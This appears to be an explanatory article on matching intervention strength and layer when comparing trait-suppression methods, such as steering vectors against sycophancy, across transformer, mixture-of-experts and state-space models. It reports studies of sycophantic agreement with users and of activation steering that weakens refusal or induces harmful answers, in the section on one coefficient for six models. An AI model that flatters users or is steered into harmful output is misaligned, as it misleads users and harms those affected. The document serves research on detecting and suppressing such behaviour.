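# Matching intervention strength and location when comparing suppression methods across model architectures

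## What does it mean to suppress a trait in different kinds of language model?

Suppressing a trait in a language model means changing the model so that it shows an unwanted behaviour less often. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the network's weights, which the network uses to compute a new set of numbers, its activations, for each text it processes. A suppression method can change the activations, disable some of the network's components or alter the weights themselves.

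Sycophancy is a common target. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines it broadly as agreeing with a user when agreement is not warranted, and lists the different ways researchers have tested for it. Some check whether a model accepts a false claim, others whether it takes the user's side in a personal conflict or supports the user's politics. The trait also varies between models. Early work by Perez and colleagues, recounted in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers.

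Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, reduced sycophancy in two models of similar size, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B (the numbers give the weights in billions). They intervened at layer 22 of 46 in Gemma and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen. For their main vectors, the coefficient, which sets the intervention's strength, was 2000 in Gemma and 200 in Qwen. Depending on how the networks work inside, these coefficients could be different strengths or the same strength on different scales.

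### Layers, the residual stream and normalization

Most large language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer as a stack of layers around one shared channel. An embedding step turns each token into a vector. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer an unembedding step turns the vector into one score (a logit) per token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The vector that runs through the whole stack, one at each token position, is the residual stream. After layer ℓ it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far:

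h_ℓ = h_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_ℓ

Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a change at one layer reaches all the layers after it.

The number of entries in the vector is the model's hidden size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4096, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 28 layers and a hidden size of 3584. Counting from zero, layer 20 is about 65% of the way through the Llama model and 74% of the way through the Qwen model. A vector found in one model cannot be added to the other because their hidden sizes differ.

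Models also differ in where they normalize, or rescale a vector to a standard size. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three placements. In the formulas, x is the stream and F is a block, one of the computing parts within a layer.

| Placement | Formula | Growth of the stream's variance with depth, after training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the addition (post-norm) | Norm(x + F(x)) | Roughly none | The original transformer of 2017 |
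| Before each block (pre-norm) | x + F(Norm(x)) | Exponential | Llama 3 |
| Before and after each block (peri-norm) | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | About linear | Gemma 2 |

Some models don't fit neatly into these categories. Kim and colleagues count the OLMo 2 models as peri-norm, but *LayerRoPE* (2026) points out that these models normalize only the block's output, x + Norm(F(x)).

In pre-norm models, the most common design, each block receives a normalized copy of the stream. If the stream and a vector added to it were both ten times as long, the next block would receive the same input. The vector's length therefore matters only relative to the stream's (its relative strength), and the same coefficient can have a small effect in one model and a large effect in another. The placement of normalization does not by itself predict the stream's scale. Gemma 2 normalizes before and after its blocks,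 which should restrain the stream's growth, but Kelkar and colleagues needed larger coefficients for Gemma 2 than for Qwen because Qwen's activations were smaller at the layer they chose.

### How three architectures process a token

Each layer of a dense transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that run in parallel, each of which can draw on the stream at the current position and all earlier ones. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes. "Dense" means that the model uses every weight in these parts to process every token. To write a reply, the model runs the latest position through all the layers, picks a token from the resulting probabilities, appends it and repeats. Attention can still access each earlier token individually, but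 this requires memory that grows with the text.

A mixture-of-experts model keeps the attention part and replaces the single feed-forward network, usually in most of its layers, with a set of smaller ones called experts. As te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *MASCing*, a router computes a score for each expert from the current token's vector, the k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. In some models, such as DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat, a few shared experts process every token and the router chooses only among the rest. The model can therefore hold many more weights than it uses on any one token. Because the router's scores depend on the token's vector, adding another vector to it before the router can change which experts are chosen.

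A state-space model dispenses with attention. Each layer carries a memory of fixed size, the state s, and updates it at every token:

s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + B_t x_t,  y_t = C_t s_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t and y_t is its output. In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, these quantities depend on the current input, so the layer can keep some information and let other information fade. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether methods built for transformers still work on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design. Both have a residual stream with normalization before each block, so researchers can add a vector to the stream exactly as they would in a transformer. Paulo and colleagues also added vectors to the state, where a change can carry over to later tokens.

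### Four kinds of intervention

The simplest intervention adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The steering vector v is a direction associated with the trait, and α is the coefficient. Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means, a method that Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They run the model on texts that show the trait and texts that do not, average each set's activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) does this with matched pairs of answers. Kelkar and colleagues built their CAA vector from about 2,000 two-option questions. The vector points toward sycophancy, so suppression requires a negative α.

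The coefficient α directly controls the strength of the intervention and has no natural upper limit. Too small a value does nothing, and too large a value ruins the text. The formula also doesn't specify which token positions receive the vector. Kelkar and colleagues applied it at all of them, whereas *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering only the last token at each step of generation worked better. The same α can therefore correspond to different overall intervention strengths in different papers.

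A second family of methods removes a direction from the stream:

h' = h − β(u·h)u

Here u is a vector of length 1, and u·h measures how much of that direction the stream currently contains. In every model, β = 0 changes nothing, β = 1 removes the component, and β = 2 flips its sign. However, the size of the change depends on u·h. If u·h is 6 at one token and 0.5 at the next, full removal moves the stream by 6 and then by 0.5, while an added vector moves it equally far both times. A given β therefore doesn't correspond to any single α. For methods that project or rotate activations, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sweeps an interpolation weight or an angle, because these methods have no setting directly comparable with an additive coefficient.

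Researchers can also switch off components such as attention heads, single neurons or experts. If a layer's contribution is a sum over its components, each multiplied by a factor m,

Δ = m_1Δ_1 + m_2Δ_2 + … + m_CΔ_C

then every m is normally 1, and switching off a component sets its m to 0. For one component this is a yes-or-no choice with no strength to sweep. The graded quantity is how many components to disable. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, for example, ranked neurons by how selective they were for a language and then disabled the top fraction. Experts allow something finer. te Lintelo and colleagues add positive or negative amounts to the router's scores, which makes an expert more or less likely to be chosen without forbidding it outright, and that brings back a continuous setting.

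The last option changes the weights, W' = W + ΔW, most often by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) describes fine-tuning audio language models on a mixture of 5,000 examples, which lowered sycophancy in every setting tested. This procedure has no equivalent of α while the model runs. Its strength depends on the amount of training, the learning rate and the choice of examples, although one can adjust it afterwards by scaling the whole change by a factor λ, giving W + λΔW.

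### Measuring the trait and the damage

The trait rate is the share of test cases in which a model shows the trait. Kelkar and colleagues used 300 questions in which a user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. They showed each question with the options in both orders because Gemma strongly favored option A. Before any intervention, Gemma chose the answer matching the user's opinion 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses a stricter definition, the proportion of initially correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones after the user objects. A model's rate under one definition is a poor guide to its rate under the other. Kelkar and colleagues also report the difference log p(sycophantic answer) − log p(honest answer), which captures shifts too small to change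 the model's choice.

A trait rate can mislead on its own. A broken model that picks between two answers at random agrees with the user half the time, which for Qwen would look like a 34-point fall in sycophancy. Comparing methods therefore also requires measuring capability loss, the fall in performance on tasks the intervention was not meant to affect. Raj measured it as lost accuracy, in percentage points, on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense). The measured loss depends heavily on the tests used. Interventions selected to keep the loss on those three within 3 points lowered scores by an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the selection. That average is rough, since Raj used only 64 problems and the confidence interval included zero in 42 of 56 conditions.

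Perplexity gives a view of damage that needs no exam questions. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each actual next token in a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token_i))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Raj's interventions with the 3-point limit raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles, by 6.63% on average. Models split text into tokens differently, so their raw perplexities are not directly comparable. It is safer to compare the ratio of each model's perplexity with the intervention to its perplexity without it.

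Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions directly. With P for the next-token probabilities of the unaltered model and Q for those of the altered one,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

summed over all tokens x. It is zero when the intervention changes nothing and grows as the predictions drift apart. On prompts unrelated to the trait it becomes off-target KL, a measure of side effects. *SteerCheck* (2026) matches an anti-sycophancy vector with control vectors that produce the same off-target KL, so that a larger effect on sycophancy cannot simply reflect more disturbance overall. A large KL does not prove harm, however, because an altered model may word an equally good answer differently.

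All of these numbers overstate how well a method works if they come from the data used to build or tune it. Held-out data, which are examples kept apart for the final measurement, avoid this problem. Raj divided the sycophancy questions into 900 for constructing the vector, 300 for choosing settings and 300 for the test. Wu and colleagues found that, in one representative model, the neurons that looked most selective for a concept scored about 6 on a standard selectivity index in the data used to find them, but about 2 on fresh data.

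### Three claims, three kinds of matching

Some studies compare suppression methods within a single model. Kelkar and colleagues, for example, compared their CAA vector with vectors for roles such as Skeptic, which other researchers had extracted without using any data on sycophancy. In Gemma, the Skeptic vector lowered the sycophancy rate by 9.6 points and the CAA vector lowered it by 8.9. Their strengths matched because both vectors had length 1, entered at the same layer and had coefficients of the same size. But the study did not test general capability, so the vectors may have reduced it by different amounts. If one of the methods had been fine-tuning, the two would have had no shared unit of strength, and equal capability loss would have been the natural basis for the comparison.

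To show that one method beats another across models, a study has to make the same comparison in several models. Intervention strength can differ between models because each comparison takes place within one model. The procedure for choosing the layer and coefficient has to stay the same, but the chosen values may differ. The selected role vectors achieved on average 68% of the CAA vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, measured on the log-probability difference. Two models are too few to tell which figure is more typical. Two further roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in both models, but this required steering toward the role in Gemma and away from it in Qwen, so a fixed instruction to steer toward a critical role would not have worked in both.

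The claim that model X is easier to change than model Y is much more demanding, because the intervention has to be comparable between the models. Wu and colleagues steered concepts such as "Paris" in 17 models. When they used raw coefficients at a fixed layer, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer. The trend was no longer significant once they scaled the intervention to the residual stream and chose the layer and strength using held-out concepts, although their data don't rule out a moderate increase in steerability with model size.

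The test also has to be the same for every model. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm a user's choice and subtracted their agreement when asked a neutral question. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by an average of 7.1 points against one neutral wording and 17.0 against another. This difference is a reason to compare models only within a single wording.

Even then, a large response need not mean that a trait is easy to suppress. In the experiments of Kelkar and colleagues, Qwen responded more strongly than Gemma, but it also began at 84% and had further to fall. Random vectors, at the coefficients used for the role vectors, also lowered the log-probability difference more in Qwen (by 0.76 on average) than in Gemma (by 0.15). Qwen may be easier to steer away from sycophancy, or merely easier to disturb. The experiments don't show which, because the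 coefficients of 200 and 2000 were not matched in relative strength.

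## What goes wrong when every model gets the same settings?

Giving every model the same layer and coefficient can produce interventions of different strength, because the coefficient only multiplies a vector. If the vector has length 10, a coefficient of 2 adds a change of length 20, which is 40% of a residual stream of length 50 but 10% of one of length 200. Raj made the vectors equally long within each layer and still could not compare coefficients across layers or models, because the stream's length also changes. The layers that respond best also differ between models.

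### A trend that disappeared

Shared settings can mislead, as they did in an audit by Wu and colleagues where larger Qwen3 models at first seemed easier to steer. The audit covered 17 models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma), with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. Wu and colleagues computed each concept's vector as a difference of means, using a few sentences about the concept and some neutral ones, and added it while the model processed neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is". In the first version of the test, they left each vector at its raw length, used one coefficient and one layer for all models, and measured the probability of the target word's first token. The effect rose steadily with size across the Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B.

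However, the intervention was more than twice as strong in some models as in others, because the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the stream's length. Differences of this size can matter a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Paris vector at 0.2 of the stream's length moved a story to Paris in fluent prose, but at 0.35 the model only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". The vector's relative length had no clear relation to model size, though, so it can't by itself explain a steady rise.

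Wu and colleagues then made the test stricter. A concept passed only if its vector favored the target's words over a control's (Paris over Tokyo, for example), the control's vector did the reverse, and random vectors had no such effect. They also scaled every vector to a chosen fraction of the residual stream's norm. At first they set that fraction to 1 and fixed the layer at two-thirds of the model's depth. Later they chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested those settings on others.

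| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed settings | Pass rate, settings chosen on other concepts | Average effect with chosen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The effect is the change in the log-probability of the target's words relative to the control's. With fixed settings, the pass rates vary erratically between models and the largest model looks hard to steer, even though every vector had the same relative strength. Part of this could be noise, since the fixed-setting rates appear to come from only eight concepts, compared with 24 for the other rates. The fixed layer, at two-thirds of each model's depth, was also too shallow, since every model did best at about 80%. The best layer may be deeper still, because the search stopped at 80%. The best strength varied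 more between models than the best layer did.

With the chosen settings, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes zero, but at its upper end the effect would grow by about 3.3 between the 0.6B and 14B models, compared with an average effect of about 12. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a rise of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models. The interval reflects only the variation between concepts. The five models were trained separately, and differences between their training runs add uncertainty about any effect of size.

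To find out what had caused the original trend, Wu and colleagues tested raw and scaled vectors, each with fixed and with chosen settings. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. Raw vectors with fixed settings gave a slope of 0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62). Scaled vectors with chosen settings gave 0.31, but with a very wide interval (−2.87 to +4.05) because this test used half as many prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the raw units, the first measure or the fixed settings removes the trend. The four combinations don't establish this, because all of them used the stricter measure and the larger set of concepts. They don't show what scaling the vectors or choosing better settings would have done to the original result, or which correction mattered most.

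In the five models with 24 billion weights or more, steering still had a clear effect, from 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B to 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B. The search on these models was coarser, so the low pass rate of Qwen3 32B (0.38) is not evidence of a decline. A large effect also does not mean that the steered model remains usable. The main search covered strengths from 0.25 to 4 times the stream's length and set no limit on capability loss, although the Llama model's text had already collapsed at 0.35.

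Disabling neurons raised a similar problem. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the model's errors, disabling the top "Chinese" neurons damaged Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but disabling the top "English" neurons damaged English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When the team instead ranked neurons by how active they were for each language, in nine of the models, the effect was significant in seven of the nine for each language. If a study had applied only one ranking rule to every model, its conclusion would have depended on the rule.

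### Are larger models harder to steer?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering became less effective as models grew. They used CAA on the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2 to make the models more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. In each model they tried every layer and recorded the largest effect, y, which they fitted with a curve:

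y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of weights, in billions. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three points, so the good fit is weak evidence for a scaling law. Nearly all of the curve's decline is also between the two smaller models, with the effect falling from about 0.21 at 7B to 0.09 at 13B, and then to 0.08 at 70B.

Ali and colleagues tried every layer, which addressed the problem of location, but they didn't match strength across models. They gave each vector the average length of the activation differences it was computed from and tested no other strengths. If those differences make up a smaller share of the residual stream in a larger model, the effect will shrink even if the model responds just as much to a push of the same relative strength. Ali and colleagues suspect that the additional computation in larger models drowns out the vector. A residual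 stream with a larger norm could also weaken the effect, and their measurements can't separate the two explanations. The results support only the narrower claim that CAA vectors at their default length changed refusal less in the larger Llama 2 models. Ali and colleagues suggest scaling up the vectors as a next step.

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports sweeps over steering strength in Llama 3 8B and 70B. Both models reached the same peak effect, but the 70B model seemed to need higher strengths to get there, and its text suffered less at high strengths. Testing both models only at one low strength would have made the 70B model look harder to steer, while testing only at a strength that broke the 8B model would have made it look easier. These models are newer than Llama 2, so the result doesn't refute Ali and colleagues, but it shows that a difference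 in the strength required could be mistaken for a difference in what steering can achieve.

Another study, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), found that the average steering effect grew about 3.4-fold across the Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, with little change after 2.8 billion. These studies used different models, concepts and measures of strength, so we can't tell from their conflicting results how size affects steering. Wu and colleagues point out that unscaled vectors can make the effect appear to rise or fall with size.

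### Poor settings or poor methods?

When a method fails in a new model, the settings may be wrong or the method may not work there. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, most of which the original papers had not covered. These methods improve factual accuracy or make a model perform a task rather than suppress traits such as sycophancy, but a failure may have either of the same two causes.

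One of the methods uses function vectors. It averages the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task, adds them together and inserts the result into the residual stream. The model should then be able to do the task, such as naming a country's capital, without seeing any examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer, eight head counts (from 2 to 1,024) and eight multipliers (from 0.5 to 64). They compared the resulting accuracy with the same model's accuracy when its prompt contained five examples.

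With the multiplier fixed at its default of 1 and only two default head counts tried, 20% of the model–task pairs reached at least 90% of that accuracy. With the full search, 52% did, so many of the apparent failures came from poor settings. On the capitals task, GPT-J, a model studied closely in the original work on the method, needed only two heads. In Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The default for models of this size was at most 16 heads, which would have made the method look useless in Mistral.

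Even after the full search, 24% of the pairs stayed below half of the five-example accuracy. Da Silva and colleagues picked the best settings using the same 50 test questions on which they reported the results. This favors the full search, which had many more chances to score well by luck, so the true gain from tuning is probably smaller than the rise from 20% to 52%. The remaining failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this advantage, although some untested setting might still have worked.

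Task vectors replace the activation at one layer with an activation taken from a prompt that contains examples, so there is no multiplier to set. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer, yet only 35% of the pairs reached the 90% mark. Poorly chosen settings are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

The evidence is even stronger against the third method, DoLa, which tries to make answers more factual by comparing the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those computed from an earlier one. Da Silva and colleagues tested four ranges of earlier layers in each of ten models, then six values of a cutoff that removes unlikely tokens. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, left Llama 3 8B at 32%, and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Changing the settings barely affected this pattern. In many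 of the models, correct and incorrect answers begin to gain probability at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with any earlier one would do little to separate them.

Da Silva and colleagues also looked for features of the models that might explain the failures, including the number of layers, the number of heads and the hidden size, but found no clear pattern. Without one, there is no formula for converting good settings in one model into good settings in another, so each model needs its own search.

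### One coefficient for six models

Fixed coefficients are still common. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) used α = 3 in all six models, though they chose the layers separately for each. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code, computed the average change in its activations, and added that change to the original model as a steering vector. They aimed to produce a trait, but suppression involves the same problem of matching strengths. The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

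| Model | Steered layers (counting from zero) | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11–13 of 32 | 0.00 | 11.50 | 18.21 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 11–12 of 32 | 0.32 | 13.42 | 19.81 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22–25 of 64 | 0.00 | 19.81 | 23.32 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 22–25 of 64 | 1.60 | 21.73 | 57.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16–19 of 48 | 2.88 | 1.92 | 11.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11–13 of 32 | 2.24 | 0.64 | 20.45 |

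In every model, α = 3 adds three times the average change that fine-tuning caused at each steered layer, but that change can be large in one model and small in another. Cao and colleagues also trained four of the models for three passes through the data and the other two for one pass, and they steered between two and four layers. The interventions were therefore not matched in strength.

The design can still show that these vectors produce harmful answers in several kinds of model. Steering raised the rate of harmful answers above the original model's in all six, and did so again on a second set of harmful requests. The unmatched strengths don't undermine these comparisons because each one stays within a single model. In Qwen3.5 27B, Cao and colleagues also tried a vector from fine-tuning on secure code, with the same coefficient and layers, and it produced no harmful answers. This suggests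 that the vector's direction matters, although they didn't give the two vectors the same length.

The results can't show that Qwen2.5 Coder is more vulnerable than Gemma 3, even though their rates of harmful answers were 57.51% and 11.18%. The steering coefficient (α) of 3 may be close to the most effective value in one model and too low or too high in the other. Cao and colleagues varied the strength only in Qwen3.5 27B, using layers 0–15. The rate of harmful answers was 0.32% at α = 1, 8.63% at 2, 37.38% at 2.5 and 12.78% at 3. At 5 it was zero, because only four of the 313 answers were still coherent. Steering these layers produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning (19.81%) only at α = 2.5, so whether steering is worse than fine-tuning also depends on the strength.

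Cao and colleagues also report that larger Qwen3.5 models tended to be more affected. The steered rates rise from 18.21% to 23.32% with size, but on the second set of requests the 9B model had a higher rate than the 27B model. The increase is also smaller than the difference between two results for the 27B model, which had a rate of 33.55% in a separate comparison of layers that used the same coefficient, layers and requests.

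## Which layer in one model corresponds to a layer in another?

The layers that Cao and colleagues steered in their six models, such as 11–13 of 32 and 22–25 of 64, look unrelated, but all of them lie between 34% and 42% of the way through the model. Relative depth expresses this position as one number. In a model with L layers, counted from zero, layer ℓ has the relative depth

δ = ℓ/(L − 1)

so the first layer has δ = 0 and the last has δ = 1. To find the matching layer in another model, multiply δ by the index of that model's last layer and round the result. Layer 13 of 32 has δ = 13/31, or about 0.42. In a model with 28 layers, 13/31 × 27 is about 11.3, which gives layer 11. In a model with 80 layers, 13/31 × 79 is about 33.1, which gives layer 33.

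Rounding to the nearest layer is less precise in shallow models. Neighboring layers are 0.067 apart in relative depth in a 16-layer model such as Llama 3.2 1B, so the nearest layer can be off from the intended depth by 0.03. In an 80-layer model, the difference is less than 0.01.

### Counting and reading layers

Some papers number layers from zero and others from one. If a paper counts from one, "layer 13" of a 32-layer model has index 12 and a relative depth of 0.39, which corresponds to index 10 in a 28-layer model and index 31 in an 80-layer model. Misreading it as index 13 causes an error of one layer in the 32-layer model and two in the 80-layer model. Some papers also calculate relative depth by dividing the index by the number of layers, L, instead of L − 1, which gives slightly lower values. For index 16 in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, dividing by L gives 0.62 and dividing by L − 1 gives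 0.64.

A second source of error is where a researcher reads the residual stream. The stream after layer 12 is the same vector that enters layer 13, so "the activation at layer 13" can mean the vector before or after that layer's contribution. Raj reads the vector after it. Some software returns a list that starts with the embedding, so item 13 is the stream after layer 12 when items and layers are both numbered from zero. Someone who computes a steering vector from that item and adds it after layer 13 has unintentionally applied it one layer later than where it was read.

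The formula also treats every layer as an equal step. Falcon Mamba 7B has 64 blocks and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, but a Mamba block and a transformer layer don't do the same amount of processing. Dividing by the total number of layers corrects for this if the processing is spread evenly through each model, but not if one model does most of it early and another does most of it late.

### Do equal depths hold similar representations?

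*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides the best evidence for matching layers by relative depth. Wolfram and Schein compared 24 models with 16 to 80 layers. Most were dense transformers, but they included Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, and Falcon Mamba. They ran 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, through each model and recorded the residual stream after every layer at the last token of each text.

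Because the models' hidden sizes differ, Wolfram and Schein compared lists of neighbors instead of the vectors themselves. At each layer, they found the ten other texts whose vectors were most similar to each text's vector. The similarity of two layers is the average fraction of these ten neighbors that they share. Two unrelated lists would share about 0.5% of their neighbors.

For one text, about training for ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had seven of ten neighbors in common. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model had six in common. But layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model had none in common. The two models therefore seem to pass through a similar series of representations, each different from the last.

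Wolfram and Schein then compared every layer of each model with every layer of every other model. If layers at the same relative depth correspond, the similarity scores for each pair of models should be highest along the diagonal of a table that runs from the first layers of both models to the last. In every pair, the average score was higher near the diagonal than away from it. To test whether this could be chance, they divided each table into blocks of five by five layers and shuffled the blocks 100,000 times, which preserves the similarity between adjacent layers but removes the diagonal pattern. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.005.

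This test shows a broad correspondence between layers, but it doesn't identify a single matching layer. The region counted as the diagonal widens when two models differ in depth. For models with 80 and 32 layers, it includes 49 of the larger model's layers for each layer of the smaller one. The layers in the ice-climbing example also match only loosely. If Wolfram and Schein count layers from one, as their notation suggests, layer 10 of Llama is at a relative depth of 0.29 and layer 20 of Gemma is at 0.46.

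One study reports that the best-matching layers are always close to equal relative depth. However, in its comparison of Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) with Mistral 7B (32 layers), the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to only a few in the smaller one. The study suggests that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one. Taken literally, this would pair layer 13 of 32 with roughly layer 13 of 80, whereas equal relative depth would pair it with layer 33. Matching by relative depth is therefore safest between models with similar numbers of layers.

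The correspondence also depends on the input text. The diagonal disappeared when the inputs were random strings of characters. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B matched at all depths on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts that tested instruction-following. This matters because researchers usually suppress traits in instruction-tuned models, on prompts that look more like instructions than news articles. None of the 24 models came from the Qwen family, which many steering studies use.

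### Measuring a layer map with CKA

Instead of assuming that equal depths match, researchers can measure which layers are most similar. A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Run the same n texts through both models and take one vector per text from each layer. Subtract the layer's average vector from each of them, then compute the dot product of every pair of texts. This gives an n × n table for each layer, K for the first model and M for the second, and

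CKA = Σ K_ij M_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ M_ij²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of texts i and j. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional, meaning that both layers arrange the texts in the same way. Since each table has one row and one column per text, the models' hidden sizes don't matter. With few texts, even unrelated layers score above zero. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used a debiased version, which corrects this so that unrelated layers score zero on average.

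Comparing every layer of a 32-layer model with every layer of a 28-layer model produces 896 CKA scores. Instead of using the formula, layer 13 of the first model can be matched to the layer of the second model with the highest score in its row. If several layers score almost equally well, the map should give a range, because small changes in the texts could change which layer scores highest. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten doesn't change CKA, so the map can be used to choose the location of an intervention but not its coefficient.

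A few very large activations can dominate a CKA score. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2 0.5B and FLAN-T5, a model with a different kind of attention. CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models but 0.81 for versions with random weights. The share of common neighbors was higher for the trained models (0.18–0.30) than for the random ones (0.05–0.06), as expected. Murphy and Brostow limited extreme activations before computing CKA, and this alone raised the score between language models from 0.76 to 0.88. A layer map is more trustworthy if it holds under a different similarity measure and scores well above the same map for untrained models.

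The choice of texts matters as much as the measure. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared how 16 models rank the distances between texts, mainly at the second-to-last layer. The correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts but only 0.10 among the closest neighbors. Models agree that a recipe is unlike a court report, but they agree much less about which of two similar recipes is closer to a third.

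Suppression depends on fine distinctions, such as the difference between a sycophantic and an honest answer to the same question. A layer map built from web text could match layers by how they represent topics and miss this difference. Agreement doesn't drop for every fine distinction, though. Wu and Khosla found a correlation of 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning, about the same as for a varied set, but only 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form. The safest texts for building a layer map are therefore the contrasting pairs used to build the steering vector.

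### Similar layers can respond differently

The same intervention can have different effects at two layers with high CKA. CKA compares the activations that ordinary texts produce, but the effect of an intervention depends on what later layers do with a changed activation. Suppose a layer in one model has high CKA with a layer in another, and both separate sycophantic from honest answers equally well. Later layers in the first model use this difference to choose the answer, while those in the second rely on information that only appears after the matched layer. Adding the same kind of vector at both layers would change only the first model's answers.

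Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert activations from the middle of one model into activations for the middle of another. For three pairs of models, the converted activation for a new question was closest to the target model's own activation for that question in 45–50% of cases, against 5% by chance. He then inserted the converted activations into the target model while it wrote, and checked whether the text reflected the original question. For the pair Qwen2 0.5B and Phi-3 mini, it did in 7 of 30 trials, and never when he inserted the activation for a different question. For the two pairs that targeted Mistral 7B, it never did, although the conversion had worked just as well.

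Zero successes in 30 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%, so a weak effect in Mistral remains possible. The intervention also changed only one token position after one layer. The result shows that a good match between representations doesn't guarantee a response, but not how often a good match fails to produce one.

Murphy and Brostow found more favorable evidence when they compared how activations affect the output in 23 language models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, at 16 evenly spaced depths. They used CKA to measure how similarly different models arrange these directions. Between models from different families, the average score at equal depths rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the depth. Shuffling the word labels reduced the score to 0.002.

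The vectors that the models use to score words at the end already reach 0.64, so some of this agreement has little to do with the layers. These scores compare only equal depths, so they can't show whether another pairing would match better. When each model received its own vector for the same word, the side effects on other words agreed only partly between models, with rank correlations of about 0.45 for these directions and 0.62–0.68 for vectors built from activations. Equal depth makes similar responses more likely, but a study still has to measure the response in each model.

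### The layers that searches choose

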